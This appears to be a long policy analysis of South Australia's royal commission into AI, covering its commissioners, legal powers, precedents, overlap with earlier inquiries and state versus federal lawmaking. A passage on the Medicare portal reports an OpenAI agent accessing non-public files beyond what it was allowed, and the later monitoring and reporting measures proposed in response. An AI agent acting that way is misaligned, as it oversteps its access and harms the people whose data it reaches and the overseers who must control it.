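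One reply is that few people understand AI well enough to advise a government on it, and many of them have worked for the companies that make it. This is a good defence of appointing Manning, because an inquiry without a strong technical member could easily believe whatever witnesses told it. It is a weaker defence of appointing Pounder, because Australia has other people who know technology policy, and the Commission could have called her as a witness. But she knows how an AI company prepares its case for a minister, which should help her spot what OpenAI leaves out of its submission.

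The panel's make-up also offers some protection. The chair comes from outside the industry and has long experience of weighing evidence from parties with a financial interest. Pounder is one of three commissioners, and neither of the others has a reported tie to OpenAI. The memorandum does not bind the commissioners, because the government signed it and they did not. Once the Governor has issued the letters patent, the commissioners can recommend that the state drop the agreement.

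Nobody appears to have objected publicly to any of the commissioners. In August, before anyone knew who would sit on the inquiry, opposition leader Ashton Hurn attacked its cost and the risk that it would duplicate earlier work. The Queenslander mentioned Pounder's work with OpenAI in its report on the appointments and quoted no critic of it. The lack of objections may only be because few people have looked into the commissioners, as the government's wording gave little information about them.

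Declaring interests would answer many of the doubts, but the government announced no rules for doing so when it named the panel, and the Commission does not seem to have a public register. Ross is already covered by a simple one at the Net Zero Economy Authority, which lists each board member's interests and the dates they were declared and ended. For example, it shows that a union president on the board gave up his union post on 31 December 2025. A similar register for the Commission would show when Pounder stopped working for OpenAI, and could list the companies in which Manning has a stake. If one of those companies came before the inquiry, Manning could leave that question to the other two commissioners.

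## How does such a commission work, and what came of earlier ones?

The law gives South Australian royal commissioners strong powers to get evidence from people in the state. It is much less clear whether those powers apply to anyone outside the state. This matters for an inquiry into AI because most of the companies that build AI are elsewhere.

In 2018, a South Australian royal commission into the Murray-Darling Basin, the river system the state shares with the states upstream, tried to summon federal officials. The dispute went to the High Court, Australia's highest court.

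### Setting up the inquiry

The public can comment on a royal commission's terms of reference before the Governor issues the letters patent. In 2014 the state took comments until 12 August on draft terms for a royal commission into child protection, according to *Royal Commission into the safety of at risk children* (2014) on YourSAy, the government's consultation website. The Malinauskas government does not appear to have published a draft for the Commission. It had seven weeks between the announcement and the appointments, and a draft would have given people in Tailem Bend a chance to object before data centres were left out of the terms.

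The wording of a commission's terms of reference can take an inquiry a long way from its original purpose. Webster recounts in *History Repeating* that Premier Jay Weatherill announced the Murray-Darling inquiry in late 2017 to investigate "water theft" in the upstream states. But its terms also covered "any legislative or other impediments" to the aims of the federal Water Act and the Basin Plan, which limits how much water people can take from the rivers. The commissioner, Sydney barrister Bret Walker, used that phrase to question the plan's legal basis.

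In an issues paper of April 2018, Walker argued that the Murray-Darling Basin Authority, the federal agency in charge of the plan, had to set the limit on environmental grounds alone. The agency had sought equal environmental, social and economic outcomes, and the federal government's lawyers had advised that this was legal. If Walker was right, irrigators would probably have to give up more water. His inquiry had begun three months earlier with water theft, but Webster calls the issues paper a "roadmap" for a court challenge to the plan.

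Ross, Pounder and Manning have similar freedom, because terms as broad as theirs could support a chapter that the premier never had in mind.

### What the 1917 Act allows

Section 10 of the Royal Commissions Act 1917 lets commissioners summon people to give evidence and require them to produce documents. If someone refuses, section 11 lets the chair jail them for up to three months or impose a penalty of up to $1,000, with jail for anyone who doesn't pay, according to a court submission by the Attorney General for New South Wales (2018). The Act also provides for a warrant to bring a person before the inquiry.

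A $1,000 penalty is trivial for a large technology company. Jail is a more serious threat, but only to a manager who ignores the summons, since a company can't go to jail.

The commissioners are not bound by the rules of evidence that courts follow and can gather information as they see fit. That should help with AI, where much of the evidence consists of companies' own tests and economists' projections. If the commissioners find signs of a crime, they can report them to the police.

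The Act also protects witnesses, according to YourSAy's *Changing South Australia's Royal Commissions Laws* (2021). Commissioners can add practical protections. InDaily's *child protection inquiry calls submissions* (2014) reported that Margaret Nyland, who led the child protection inquiry, refused anonymous submissions but accepted confidential ones, which she promised not to disclose unless a law or court order required it. The same arrangement would suit a nurse who wants to describe mistakes made by an AI system at her hospital. However, evidence from private sessions may carry less weight if the commissioners cannot test it or mention it in their report, according to the Law Handbook. The hospital also could not respond to a complaint it had not been told about.

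The state has considered replacing the Act. In February 2020 it appointed Ann Vanstone, a former judge, to review the law, and she compared it with the federal, New South Wales, Victorian and New Zealand models. She recommended a new Inquiries Act with three tiers, each with different powers: royal commissions, commissions of inquiry and government inquiries. The government drafted a bill and took comments until April 2021, but YourSAy still lists the outcome as pending. One of the lower tiers might have suited an inquiry into AI policy, which may never need to threaten anyone with jail.

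### How the Murray-Darling inquiry lost its witnesses

Walker wanted to question Basin Authority officials about the plan. Because they were outside South Australia, he first needed permission from the state's Supreme Court under a federal law on serving legal documents across state borders. He got it on 30 May 2018, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Chronology of the Plaintiffs* (2018). Over the next two days he summonsed six current and former officials, including the Authority's chief executive, Phillip Glyde. He also demanded documents from the Authority and the federal agriculture department.

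The federal government and the Basin Authority went to the High Court on 13 June to stop Walker. In *murray darling basin royal commission*, Matt Canavan, then a federal minister, told the Senate that the government was willing to assist the inquiry but that a state royal commission could not use coercive powers against federal agencies and their employees. He added that some of the documents contained privileged legal information. Walker undertook not to act on the summonses while the case was pending.

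The case was partly about what the 1917 Act meant. The federal government argued that the Act did not apply to it. South Australia conceded before the hearing that the chair could not punish the federal government, people sued on its behalf or residents of other states. But it maintained that Walker could summon them.

New South Wales joined the case and argued that Walker could not summon people living in other states. Two of the people he had summoned lived in New South Wales, which was also one of the upstream states whose water users had prompted the inquiry. The state argued that punishing someone for ignoring a summons is a judicial power, and a royal commission is not a court. In *Burns v Corbett*, decided earlier that year, the High Court had held that a state can give judicial power over certain disputes, including those between a state and a resident of another state, only to a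 court. New South Wales said this meant Walker could not punish an interstate witness. Because the powers to summon and to punish form a single scheme, it argued, he could not summon one either. Otherwise the South Australian parliament would have created a legal duty that nobody could enforce.

This looks like the better reading, because it is hard to see why a parliament would write a summons that people could safely ignore. New South Wales also pointed out that a state can deal with interstate witnesses by letting a court punish them, as its own royal commissions law does.

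The federal government also argued that, even if the Act did cover federal officials, the constitution prevented a state from interfering with the federal government's capacity to carry out its own laws or overriding its immunity from having to hand over documents. New South Wales argued that this immunity had only ever applied to lawsuits in which the government was a party, not to inquiries.

The dispute also kept other witnesses away from Walker's inquiry. Some staff of CSIRO, the national science agency, decided not to appear until the High Court had ruled, saying they respected its process. Richard Beasley, the lawyer assisting the inquiry, called this "disappointing", according to InDaily's *CSIRO staff opt out of River Murray royal commission* (2018). The state's attorney-general, Vickie Chapman, told InDaily (2018) that the case might affect every state and national royal commissions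 Act.

The case never reached its hearing, which the court had set for 9 October. Walker's report was due by 1 February 2019, and he had to finish it by 3 December to allow for printing, as The New Daily's *Murray-Darling High Court challenge dropped; commission won't cross-examine bureaucrats* (2018) reported. In August he told Chapman that even if he won, he would not have time to reissue the summonses and hear the officials. She refused to extend his deadline. Labor had set up the inquiry before her Liberal government came to office in March, and the new government had less reason than Labor to want it to succeed.

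Walker withdrew the summonses. The two sides ended the case by consent on 28 August, according to the High Court of Australia's record of *The Commonwealth of Australia & Anor v. Commissioner Bret Walker SC & Anor* (2018). The federal government had kept its officials away from the commission without winning a judgment, and the legal questions are still open.

### Whom could the Commission compel?

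The 2018 case leaves the Commission with firm powers at home and doubtful ones elsewhere:

| Witness | Position |
|---|---|
| A person or company in South Australia | The commissioners can summon them and demand documents; the chair can punish people who refuse |
| A person living in another state | The commissioners would need court permission to serve a summons; the state conceded in 2018 that the chair could not punish a refusal |
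| A federal official | The federal government denies that a state can compel its officials, and the High Court has not ruled |
| A company based in another state | Uncertain |
| A company in California | Almost certainly beyond reach without its cooperation |

A company in Sydney is a harder case than a person who lives there. The High Court held in 1922 that a company is not a "resident" of a state under the relevant part of the constitution, so the state's concession about interstate residents may not protect it. But the employee who had to appear for the company might well be such a resident.

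The commission's power over a company in California is more clearly limited. The law Walker used to serve his summonses covers service within Australia, and South Australia has no practical way to fine or jail someone in San Francisco. The commission could more easily get documents from a company's Australian office than from its headquarters.

AI companies will probably be happy to appear before the commission. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement with the state and a product to sell. Companies will probably be less willing to volunteer unfavourable information, such as internal tests in which their models gave students wrong answers. The commissioners could tell a company that they will draw their own conclusions if it withholds the results. They could also ask South Australian customers for their records of the product's mistakes.

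If the commissioners do want to compel companies to give evidence, they need to start early. In 2018, the High Court case was due to be heard 118 days after it began. At that pace, a company that challenged a summons on 1 February 2027 would get its hearing at the end of May, a month before the final report is due. Even if the company lost, its evidence could come too late to be useful.

The commissioners may have less trouble with the state's own agencies. New South Wales argued in 2018 that a royal commission hardly needs to compel the government that set it up, which is true as long as that government cooperates. The premier can tell a department to hand over its AI trial results, and if he publicly promised to do so, the commissioners would not need a summons.

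### Inquiries with more than one government behind them

A national royal commission can avoid some of these problems by holding letters patent from the states as well as the federal government, as the royal commission on antisemitism, set up in 2026, does. The commissioner can then use both federal and state powers. The federal Royal Commissions Act 1902 has sections on concurrent powers under state laws and on evidence outside Australia (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018).

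The Commission has only South Australia's authority. A joint inquiry would have been better placed to question federal officials about AI, but Malinauskas had not told the prime minister about his plan before announcing it. Getting other governments to agree on terms of reference and commissioners would also have taken time.

States have set up royal commissions without the federal government before. In 1902 the premiers of New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia set up a joint one on sharing the waters of the Murray, with one commissioner from each state. Seven leading legal scholars gave it detailed evidence. The states settled the issue by negotiation and signed an agreement in 1914.

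Webster finds that over 130 years South Australia has repeatedly examined its legal rights to the river, sometimes through a royal commission, and has threatened to go to court, but the governments have always settled by political agreement. He thought Walker's inquiry was mainly meant to put pressure on the federal government and the upstream states. He pointed out that if South Australia had only wanted legal advice, it could have hired Walker and kept the advice confidential.

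Malinauskas could use the Commission in a similar way. If a recommendation needs a federal law, Canberra would find it harder to ignore a public report by a former Federal Court judge and a Stanford professor than a letter from the premier. He is also on better terms with Canberra than Weatherill was, because Labor governs both South Australia and the country.

### Gathering the evidence

The government has promised consultation, including written submissions and industry roundtables. According to Information Age, Malinauskas said as the commissioners began work that "there is no point mucking about here". But the Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *royal commission into artificial intelligence announced* (2026), dated 8 October, gives no closing date for submissions and no location for a forum.

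Submissions are usually the easiest way for an ordinary person to take part. Anyone can write to a royal commission about a matter within its terms of reference, and some inquiries now accept videos. The commissioners usually publish submissions unless the author asks them not to. The royal commission into early childhood education and care added guiding questions to its final call for submissions, which closed on 19 May 2023, according to YourSAy's *Final call for submissions now open* (2023). The Commission would do well to include specific questions too. Asking a teacher which tasks she has stopped setting because students can do them with a chatbot would produce more useful information than asking people what they think of AI.

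South Australia's Royal Commission into Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence says it engaged with more than 5,000 people across the state. To match that total in nine months, the AI commission would have to hear from about 18 people a day, including weekends. The earlier commission took written submissions, held public hearings and community consultations, requested data and documents, and offered an online tool called "Share With Us". It also had an advisory group and an Aboriginal Partnership Committee.

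The AI commission may not need as much personal testimony as an inquiry into violence, where people who have sought help from the police or a refuge are often the best witnesses to how the service failed them. Workers' experience is similarly good evidence on algorithmic management, because a warehouse worker knows how the software sets her pace. But a survey of 5,000 people who fear for their jobs would not show how many jobs will be lost. The commissioners need data from employers and sound economic analysis to estimate that.

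The Commission's published programme does not mention public hearings, but the department says the Commission "will hear evidence", so it may well hold some. Roundtables are quicker to organise and people may speak more freely at them, but a hearing puts witnesses under oath and usually lets the public watch. If a company says its software can mark essays as well as a teacher, it would be useful for Manning to question its engineers in public.

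Commissioners can also publish their thinking before they finish. Walker's issues paper let the Basin Authority and the public see his legal argument nine months before his deadline. Julia Gillard, the former prime minister who led the early childhood inquiry, published an interim report in April 2023 and her final one that August. An interim report from the Commission early in 2027 would partly answer the complaint that royal commissions are too slow. It would also let employers, unions and AI companies find mistakes while the commissioners still had time to fix them. But it would add work for a panel that already has seven subjects to cover.

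### What governments did with the reports

A government usually publishes a response to a royal commission, saying which recommendations it will carry out, fully or in part. It may later report on its progress. South Australian governments have treated their recent royal commissions very differently.

The Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission reported in May 2016 with 12 recommendations. Its commissioner, Kevin Scarce, a former governor of the state, thought South Australia could make a great deal of money by storing other countries' nuclear waste, and recommended that the government pursue the idea. Weatherill, who had set up the inquiry, was interested and put the plan to a citizens' jury of more than 300 people. In November, two-thirds of them said they did not want it under any circumstances. The Liberal opposition came out against it too, and Weatherill dropped it in 2017.

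Gillard's final report on early childhood made 43 recommendations. The Malinauskas government adopted the central policy, preschool for three-year-olds, to be phased in from 2026. But Labor had promised this before it appointed her, and her task was largely to work out how to deliver it. The case shows that a royal commission can help a government carry out a policy it already wants, but it is weaker evidence that one can change a government's mind.

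The domestic violence inquiry, led by the former senator Natasha Stott Despoja, made 136 recommendations in August 2025. That is more than three times as many as Gillard made, and they involve services across government, which makes progress harder to follow. Once a minister accepts a recommendation, training police or opening new services still takes years, so it is too early to say how much lasting change the report will bring.

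Walker's report on the Murray-Darling, which he delivered in early 2019, fared differently. Most of the changes he wanted were up to the federal government and the Basin Authority, which had not asked for his advice and had gone to court to avoid his questions. The report still influences debate about the plan, though. In May 2026 Environmental Justice Australia's *Submission to the Basin Plan Review* (2026) called it "the authoritative assessment" of the plan up to 2019. The group, which campaigns for the environment and so has reason to like Walker's conclusions, urged the Basin Authority to address his key findings explicitly, which suggests the agency had not yet done so.

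These inquiries differed more in who had to act on their advice than in its quality. South Australia's government wanted to start preschool for three-year-olds and could do it with its own money and education department. The nuclear plan needed public consent and decades of support from both main parties. Walker's findings needed cooperation from governments that benefited from the existing plan, or at least preferred it. This difference explains the inquiries' results fairly well, though a handful of cases can't prove a rule.

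These cases suggest that the Commission's advice on the state's own schools and hospitals has the best chance of being carried out. If it recommends that agencies test an AI system on South Australian patients before buying it, the health minister can order them to do so. A recommendation on how OpenAI trains its models would be closer to Walker's position, because nobody in Adelaide could carry it out.

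The timing also helps, because the next state election is not due until March 2030. Malinauskas will probably still be premier when the report arrives, and Ross should not have to ask a hostile new government for more time, as Walker did. But Weatherill was still premier when he received the nuclear report, and although he had wanted the waste plan to succeed, he dropped it a little over a year later because the public opposed it.

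## Does it repeat work that other inquiries have done?

When Malinauskas announced the inquiry, opposition leader Ashton Hurn said it risked repeating work that the state parliament had already done and looked like "a $3 million headline on the taxpayer dime", InDaily reported. A parliamentary committee had examined AI in 2023 and made 15 recommendations, including that South Australia work with the federal government on clear and consistent national laws. Before the government spent more money "asking many of the same questions again", Hurn wanted to know how many of the 15 it had carried out.

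Malinauskas's "chicken feed" reply addressed the commission's cost but not whether it would repeat earlier work. An inquiry into a serious problem is justified only if it finds out something useful, and $3 million would be too much to spend on repeating an old report's findings.

Still, the inquiry's $3 million is small beside the $28 million the government pledged in its 2025–26 budget for AI trials in its own agencies, according to iTnews' *SA gov establishes 'Office for AI'*. If the commissioners' advice stopped the state from wasting 11 per cent of a programme that size, the inquiry would pay for itself. Whether they can give advice that good depends partly on what earlier inquiries left undone.

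### The 2023 state committee

Hurn was referring to the South Australian Parliament's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the 2023 state committee). Michael Brown, a Labor MP and former computer programmer, proposed it on 6 July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He became its chair, and its six members included two of Hurn's fellow Liberals, Stephen Patterson and Josh Teague.

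The Parliament of South Australia asked the committee to examine how people were using AI in the state and its economic, social and ethical implications. The committee was also to consider how AI could transform farming, mining, manufacturing and services, and what skills that would require. It was to look at the use of AI in crime, as well as privacy, data security and biased decisions, and at how the state could gain an advantage over its competitors by attracting AI research, investment and talent.

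The committee received 46 submissions and heard from 21 people at public hearings, according to the debate on its report (Parliament of South Australia, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Brown tabled the report on 14 November (Parliament of South Australia, *House of Assembly*, 2023), 131 days after he proposed the inquiry.

Members mostly liked what they heard. Brown compared AI to the railways, which also made work cheaper and frightened people. Fraser Ellis, an independent from a farming district, was impressed by evidence from the state's agriculture department about technology for controlling snails and identifying fruit fly. Brown said the recommendations were meant to build on this enthusiasm while limiting the risks, particularly loss of privacy and image-based abuse.

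The committee recommended possible legal reforms to protect people's privacy and wellbeing, consistent with the law in the rest of the country, and asked the state to coordinate with the federal government. It also asked ministers to consider a permanent body, covering the whole state government, to create and apply an AI framework based on principles such as fairness, accountability and human oversight. The framework was to draw on New South Wales' example, according to InnovationAus' *Inquiry urges SA govt to build sovereign AI capability*.

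The committee recommended a state action plan to attract AI investment. It thought South Australia should specialise in a few areas of AI. It also backed "sovereign capability", the ability to develop AI locally and rely less on overseas technology, and recommended using science and mathematics classes to prepare students for AI. The blog post *SA Leading Australia In AI Research, Development and Innovation* (tonysearl1111, 2025) lists several more recommendations, including retraining for affected workers, AI training for public servants, a "Growth Accelerator" to speed up industry's use of AI, and a trial of AI subjects in schools.

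This overlaps with most of the Commission's terms of reference. Only the use of AI to simplify state regulation looks entirely new.

But the committee seems to have treated work, the subject Malinauskas talks about most, rather lightly. Brown acknowledged that some people feared AI would make them obsolete, but said that human oversight was essential to using AI well and that the technology would probably create new jobs. Ellis saw a threat to white-collar jobs in particular, but took comfort that people had prospered after earlier upheavals. Neither told parliament how many South Australian jobs might be at risk.

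The choice of witnesses may explain the tone. Brown said they came from state departments, AI institutes and research, and called them AI experts. The Commission's list is wider and, according to the Department of the Premier and Cabinet, includes unions and "everyday South Australians".

AI has also changed a lot in three years. Brown's examples of everyday AI in 2023 included Siri and robot vacuum cleaners, as well as ChatGPT. Two weeks after tabling the report, he warned parliament that some of the technologies in it "may already be obsolete". At the time, people mostly used AI to answer questions or draft documents. By 2026 companies were selling agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The committee's rule that a human must stay involved is harder to apply to agents, because checking every step takes up most of the time they would save.

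Teague, one of the Liberal members, ended his speech by hoping parliament would "come back to and revisit" the subject before too long. He was thinking of parliament rather than three commissioners, but he clearly did not think the committee had finished the job.

### What happened to the 15 recommendations?

Hurn's question was a fair one, and the government does not appear to have answered it in public. It has done several things that fit the committee's advice:

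- **Research.** A $20 million Responsible AI Research Centre is to open at Lot Fourteen, Adelaide's innovation district. A government MP told the Parliament of South Australia (2025) that the announcement came in December 2024. It fits the committee's call for more investment in AI.
- **A minister.** In January 2025, Malinauskas made Brown assistant minister for AI and the digital economy. The committee's former chair was then in a good position to press for its recommendations.
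- **A permanent body.** The Office for AI, which sits within the state's treasury department, resembles the body the committee wanted. But the government set it up mainly to fund trials in other agencies, and planned to give it a director and four full-time staff. That is a small team to write and apply rules for a whole government.

On this evidence, the state has partly carried out at least two of the recommendations, those on research investment and a permanent body. It may well have acted on others without linking them to the report. It is unclear whether the committee prompted these actions, since a government keen on AI might have taken them anyway.

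Some of the recommendations were also very easy to satisfy. The committee asked the government only to "consider" a permanent body, a Growth Accelerator and a trial of AI subjects in schools, which it could do without adopting any of them. Ross, Pounder and Manning could avoid this problem by naming the minister responsible for each recommendation and setting a deadline. They could also start by asking each department what it did about the 15 recommendations from 2023, which would take little effort and answer Hurn's question.

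The call for consistent national laws remains unfulfilled. The state could not have met it without the federal government. This part of Hurn's criticism is still awkward for the premier, because the committee had urged the state to coordinate with the federal government, and he announced the royal commission without telling the prime minister.

### Not Australia's first AI inquiry

The Commission is Australia's first royal commission on AI, but several governments and parliaments had already held inquiries into the subject. SBS News reported in August that Australia was getting its "first major inquiry into AI", and InDaily called the Commission "a nation-first inquiry".

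The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from the Senate committee on adopting AI, recommended a new law to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the economy. A committee of the New South Wales upper house reported on AI in July 2024. The Victorian Government's *Review of artificial intelligence use in Victoria* asked the state's Commissioner for Economic Growth to recommend, by 31 October 2024, how Victoria should support the use of AI while managing its risks.

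Even the Commission's instruction to consider trust and democracy has a precedent. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* required the Senate committee to examine the threat that generative AI might pose to "democracy and trust in institutions". The Commission could reasonably take most of its national and international background from these reports and spend its own time on South Australia.

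### A second inquiry in Canberra

The royal commission overlaps most with the federal parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the federal committee), which did not exist when Hurn made her complaint. Both houses agreed to set it up on 20 August 2026, ten days after Malinauskas's announcement, according to Clayton Utz. Labor MP Jo Briskey chairs the committee, and Liberal senator Jonno Duniam is co-chair.

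The federal opposition proposed a joint select committee on AI, and the government backed it. The opposition said in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that preparing the country for AI was a job for the federal parliament. It expected the committee to cover national security, productivity, competitiveness, living standards, the adequacy of existing laws, control over Australian data, and AI's effect on communities.

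The federal committee's task was at least as broad as the Commission's, and the committee had to finish by 30 November. It had 102 days, a little more than a third of the time South Australia gave its commissioners.

Some people did not trust the committee to represent the public. A petition to the independent MP Kate Chaney on the campaign website GetUp described the inquiry as dominated by the two main political groups, Labor and the Coalition. Before the committee finished its work, an incident in the public health insurance system changed the debate.

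### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported that Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

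Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology when he appeared before the federal committee in early October. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that would let staff stop training a model if it used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. He also said the company would support a law requiring AI companies to report similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

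The federal government responded on 10 November by proposing an AI safety regulator, iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A rapid review then produced 18 recommendations. EconoTimes wrote that these included duties to report misaligned behaviour, roughly when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The reviewers also raised possible changes to the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

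A reporting duty would address the worst part of this case, which was the delay. The agent's visit went unreported for at least two months, and the Australian government could not check whether its other systems had the same weakness. A government that hears about a breach within days can fix the weakness and find out what the agent took.

The breach is also relevant to South Australia's own agreement with OpenAI. Malinauskas signed the memorandum of understanding in early August, after the breach but before the federal government was told, and he presumably did not know about it either. The state has its own health records and web portals, so the commissioners could usefully ask how quickly OpenAI would have to tell the state government about a similar incident.

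### The letter to the prime minister

The federal committee did not wait for its deadline. On the night of Monday 12 October, it sent Albanese a letter of early advice, more than six pages long, and used the Medicare breach to argue for stronger protection of Australian data. According to Xinhua, the committee wanted the government to:

- place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
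- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train those models in Australia
- immediately review the protections on its own stores of data
- change copyright settings so that Australian creators control how AI companies use their work and get paid for it
- set up a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation quickly.

An expert inside OpenAI might have told the Australian government about the breach months earlier, if the company could not stop her from reporting it. The condition on early access looks weaker. It gives Australia leverage over companies that want to train their models in the country, but a company that trains its models in Texas and sells them to Australians could ignore it.

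David Pocock, an independent senator, objected to how the committee had prepared the letter. The news agency AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser in the prime minister's office had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock said this showed the office had "pre-vetted" the recommendations. He feared the government was using the committee "to serve a political purpose", according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

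Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was still working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between the government, the opposition and the crossbench (MPs and senators outside the main parties), and said the work was about "getting above politics". She told reporters that the members had not all agreed on the overall approach but had reached consensus on the letter.

The markings show that the prime minister's office read the letter in advance and tried to influence it, but not that the committee changed anything as a result. Duniam's support is some evidence of the letter's independence, since an opposition senator has little reason to help the prime minister shape the advice he receives. Even so, it is hard to treat the letter as fully independent when the recipient's staff edited a draft.

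One advantage of a royal commission over a parliamentary committee is independence. Most committee members belong to parties whose leaders want a particular result, and government MPs often hope for promotion. The state's commissioners do not depend on Malinauskas for their careers in the same way. They could lose that advantage if they let his office mark up their drafts, so it would be sensible to rule that out publicly.

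The committee's questions also drew criticism. Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, argued in The Point that its hearing with AI companies had given them "free rein to advertise". She thought members were so interested in future systems escaping human control that they neglected present harms, such as sexualised images made from ordinary photographs and discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Her group campaigns on these issues, but she has a point about where such harms appear. A girl whose classmates have made a fake nude picture of her will probably go first to her school or the police, both of which the state runs.

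### The federal committee's final report

The federal committee's final report, published in late November, made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (24 November) says the committee wanted Australia neither to follow the bigger AI powers nor to stay on the sidelines.

Its members recommended an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had promised two weeks earlier, and a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Chaney had called for a standing committee in August as an alternative to the royal commission. An earlier federal inquiry had recommended much the same thing, a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies set up by law, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. The repetition suggests that nobody acted on the earlier proposals for a committee.

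On copyright, the committee said AI companies should pay creators for using their work to train models. It proposed a mechanism to make this easier to enforce and penalties for companies that do not comply. In its response, *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work.

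The committee also supported building data centres and training the most advanced models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved. It wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and national standards to manage the effects on energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. This is another reason for the Commission not to examine data centres.

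The committee wanted the Australian Signals Directorate, the federal agency responsible for cyber security, to get early access to the most advanced models. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reports that members also favoured safeguards on sending data overseas, a national approach to AI literacy, and giving people more control over how AI-generated content uses their image, voice and likeness. The last proposal partly addresses Newland's criticism.

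The recommendations on work are milder. The committee heard that staff often feel that managers impose AI on them. It asked the government to "encourage" earlier and more genuine consultation before employers introduce AI tools, which employers who don't want to consult can ignore. The committee also found that small businesses wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. It asked the government to work with unions and industry on productivity gains that would benefit both firms and their workers.

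Software companies thought the small business advice needed more detail. Angad Soin of Xero, which sells accounting software, said owners didn't have time to test new tools and suggested vouchers, partly funded by the government, for vetted AI products. Justin Allen of the security firm Huntress complained that the advice focused on productivity and neglected cyber security, although attackers often reach a large target through a small supplier. Both men work for companies that would gain from such spending. Still, a state could test a voucher scheme on a few hundred firms, and the commissioners could ask for such a trial.

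None of the federal committee's recommendations is law, and the federal government does not appear to have formally responded to them, though its plan for a regulator is already under way. The Australian Government (2026) took more than 16 months to respond to the Senate committee's November 2024 report, tabling its response on 1 April 2026. At that pace, it would respond to the federal committee in about March 2028, eight months after the Commission's deadline. It will probably move faster this time, because it has promised AI legislation for 2027, but the commissioners may well have to write their report without knowing which federal recommendations the government will accept.

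### What is left for the Commission?

Hurn was right about the overlap, and the federal committee has since increased it. If the commissioners spend months on copyright, safety tests for the most advanced models or a general account of AI's promise and dangers, they will repeat work that others have done, mostly on matters the state cannot decide.

The earlier inquiries were weakest on detail about South Australia. The 2023 state committee examined the state directly, but it reported before AI agents were in common use, and many of its recommendations were general. The federal committee had newer evidence, but its recommendations are for the federal government, which does not run Adelaide's schools or hospitals. Neither inquiry seems to have settled which local jobs are most exposed to AI, or what a hospital should do before using AI to help diagnose patients.

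The commissioners have the federal report seven months before their own is due, so they can accept its account of the national problems and concentrate on what the state should do about them. They could also check whether its ideas would work locally, for instance by asking state employees whether anyone consulted them before bringing AI tools into their offices.

The table compares what the inquiries asked or recommended on each of the Commission's subjects.

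| The Commission's task | 2023 state committee | Federal committee | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | How AI could transform farming, mining, manufacturing and services | Productivity, competitiveness and help for small business | Which state measures would get local firms to use AI profitably |
| Social benefits and harms | Crime, privacy and bias | Effects on communities; control over one's image and voice | How state schools, police and health services should help people whom AI harms |
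| Law | Reforms consistent with national law | Adequacy of existing laws; a safety regulator | Which gaps the state should fill if federal law leaves them open |
| Work | Skills and retraining | Consultation before AI tools arrive | Which South Australian jobs are most exposed, and what help is worth paying for |
| Education | AI in the curriculum and safe use at all ages | A national approach to AI literacy | How to teach and assess students who have a chatbot at home |
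| Simpler state regulation | Not among its questions | Not a federal matter | Nearly all of it |
| Public service | A permanent body and a framework for agencies | Protection of federal data | Who answers for an AI system's mistakes, and how safe the state's own data is |
| Trust and democracy (to consider) | Not among its questions, though members discussed faked politicians | Control over one's image and voice | How to protect the 2030 state election from faked recordings |

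## Which AI rules can a state make, and should it make them?

South Australia can regulate most uses of AI within its borders, as long as its rules don't conflict with federal law. It can decide how its own schools, hospitals and offices use AI, and it has considerable power over workplace safety, discrimination, surveillance and crime. It has almost no power over copyright, or over pay and hours in private companies. The federal parliament has not yet passed a law specifically about AI, but the federal government wants one in early 2027, while the commissioners are still working.

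### How the constitution divides power

Section 51 of the Australian constitution lists about 40 subjects on which the federal parliament can make laws. They include copyright, companies, trade across state and national borders, and postal, telephone "and other like services", a category that now includes the internet. The states can legislate on anything that isn't on the list, such as schools, hospitals, policing and most crime. They can also legislate on most subjects on the list, because few belong to the federal parliament alone.

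So a state law and a federal law often cover the same conduct. If they conflict, the federal law prevails under section 109, and the state law is invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. The clearest conflict is when nobody could obey both laws. A state law can also be invalid because the federal parliament meant its law to be the only one on the subject, which lawyers call "covering the field".

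The High Court applied that test in 1983, in *Viskauskas v Niland*. New South Wales and the federal parliament had both banned racial discrimination, in similar terms. The court held that the federal parliament had intended its Act to be the complete law on the subject, so the state's ban could not operate alongside it. The federal parliament then amended the Act to allow state bans.

A federal AI law could override state laws in the same way, or expressly allow them. When the bill appears, the commissioners should look for a clause that preserves state laws, because the lawfulness of some of their recommendations could depend on it. In their July announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a "simple, consistent regulatory framework" for large data centres and AI training, which suggests that the states will have little room to make their own rules on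 either.

Until that bill passes, South Australia could probably make its own safety law for AI developers, but doing so would be a poor use of the state's time. Federal law might displace the state law within months, and the state would struggle to enforce it against a company in California.

### The state's levers

| Area | Main lawmaker | What South Australia could do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public schools, hospitals, police and public service | State | Decide which systems staff use, and on what conditions |
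| Government purchasing | State | Put testing, safety and reporting terms into contracts |
| Workplace safety | State, following a national model | Set duties for software that allocates or paces work |
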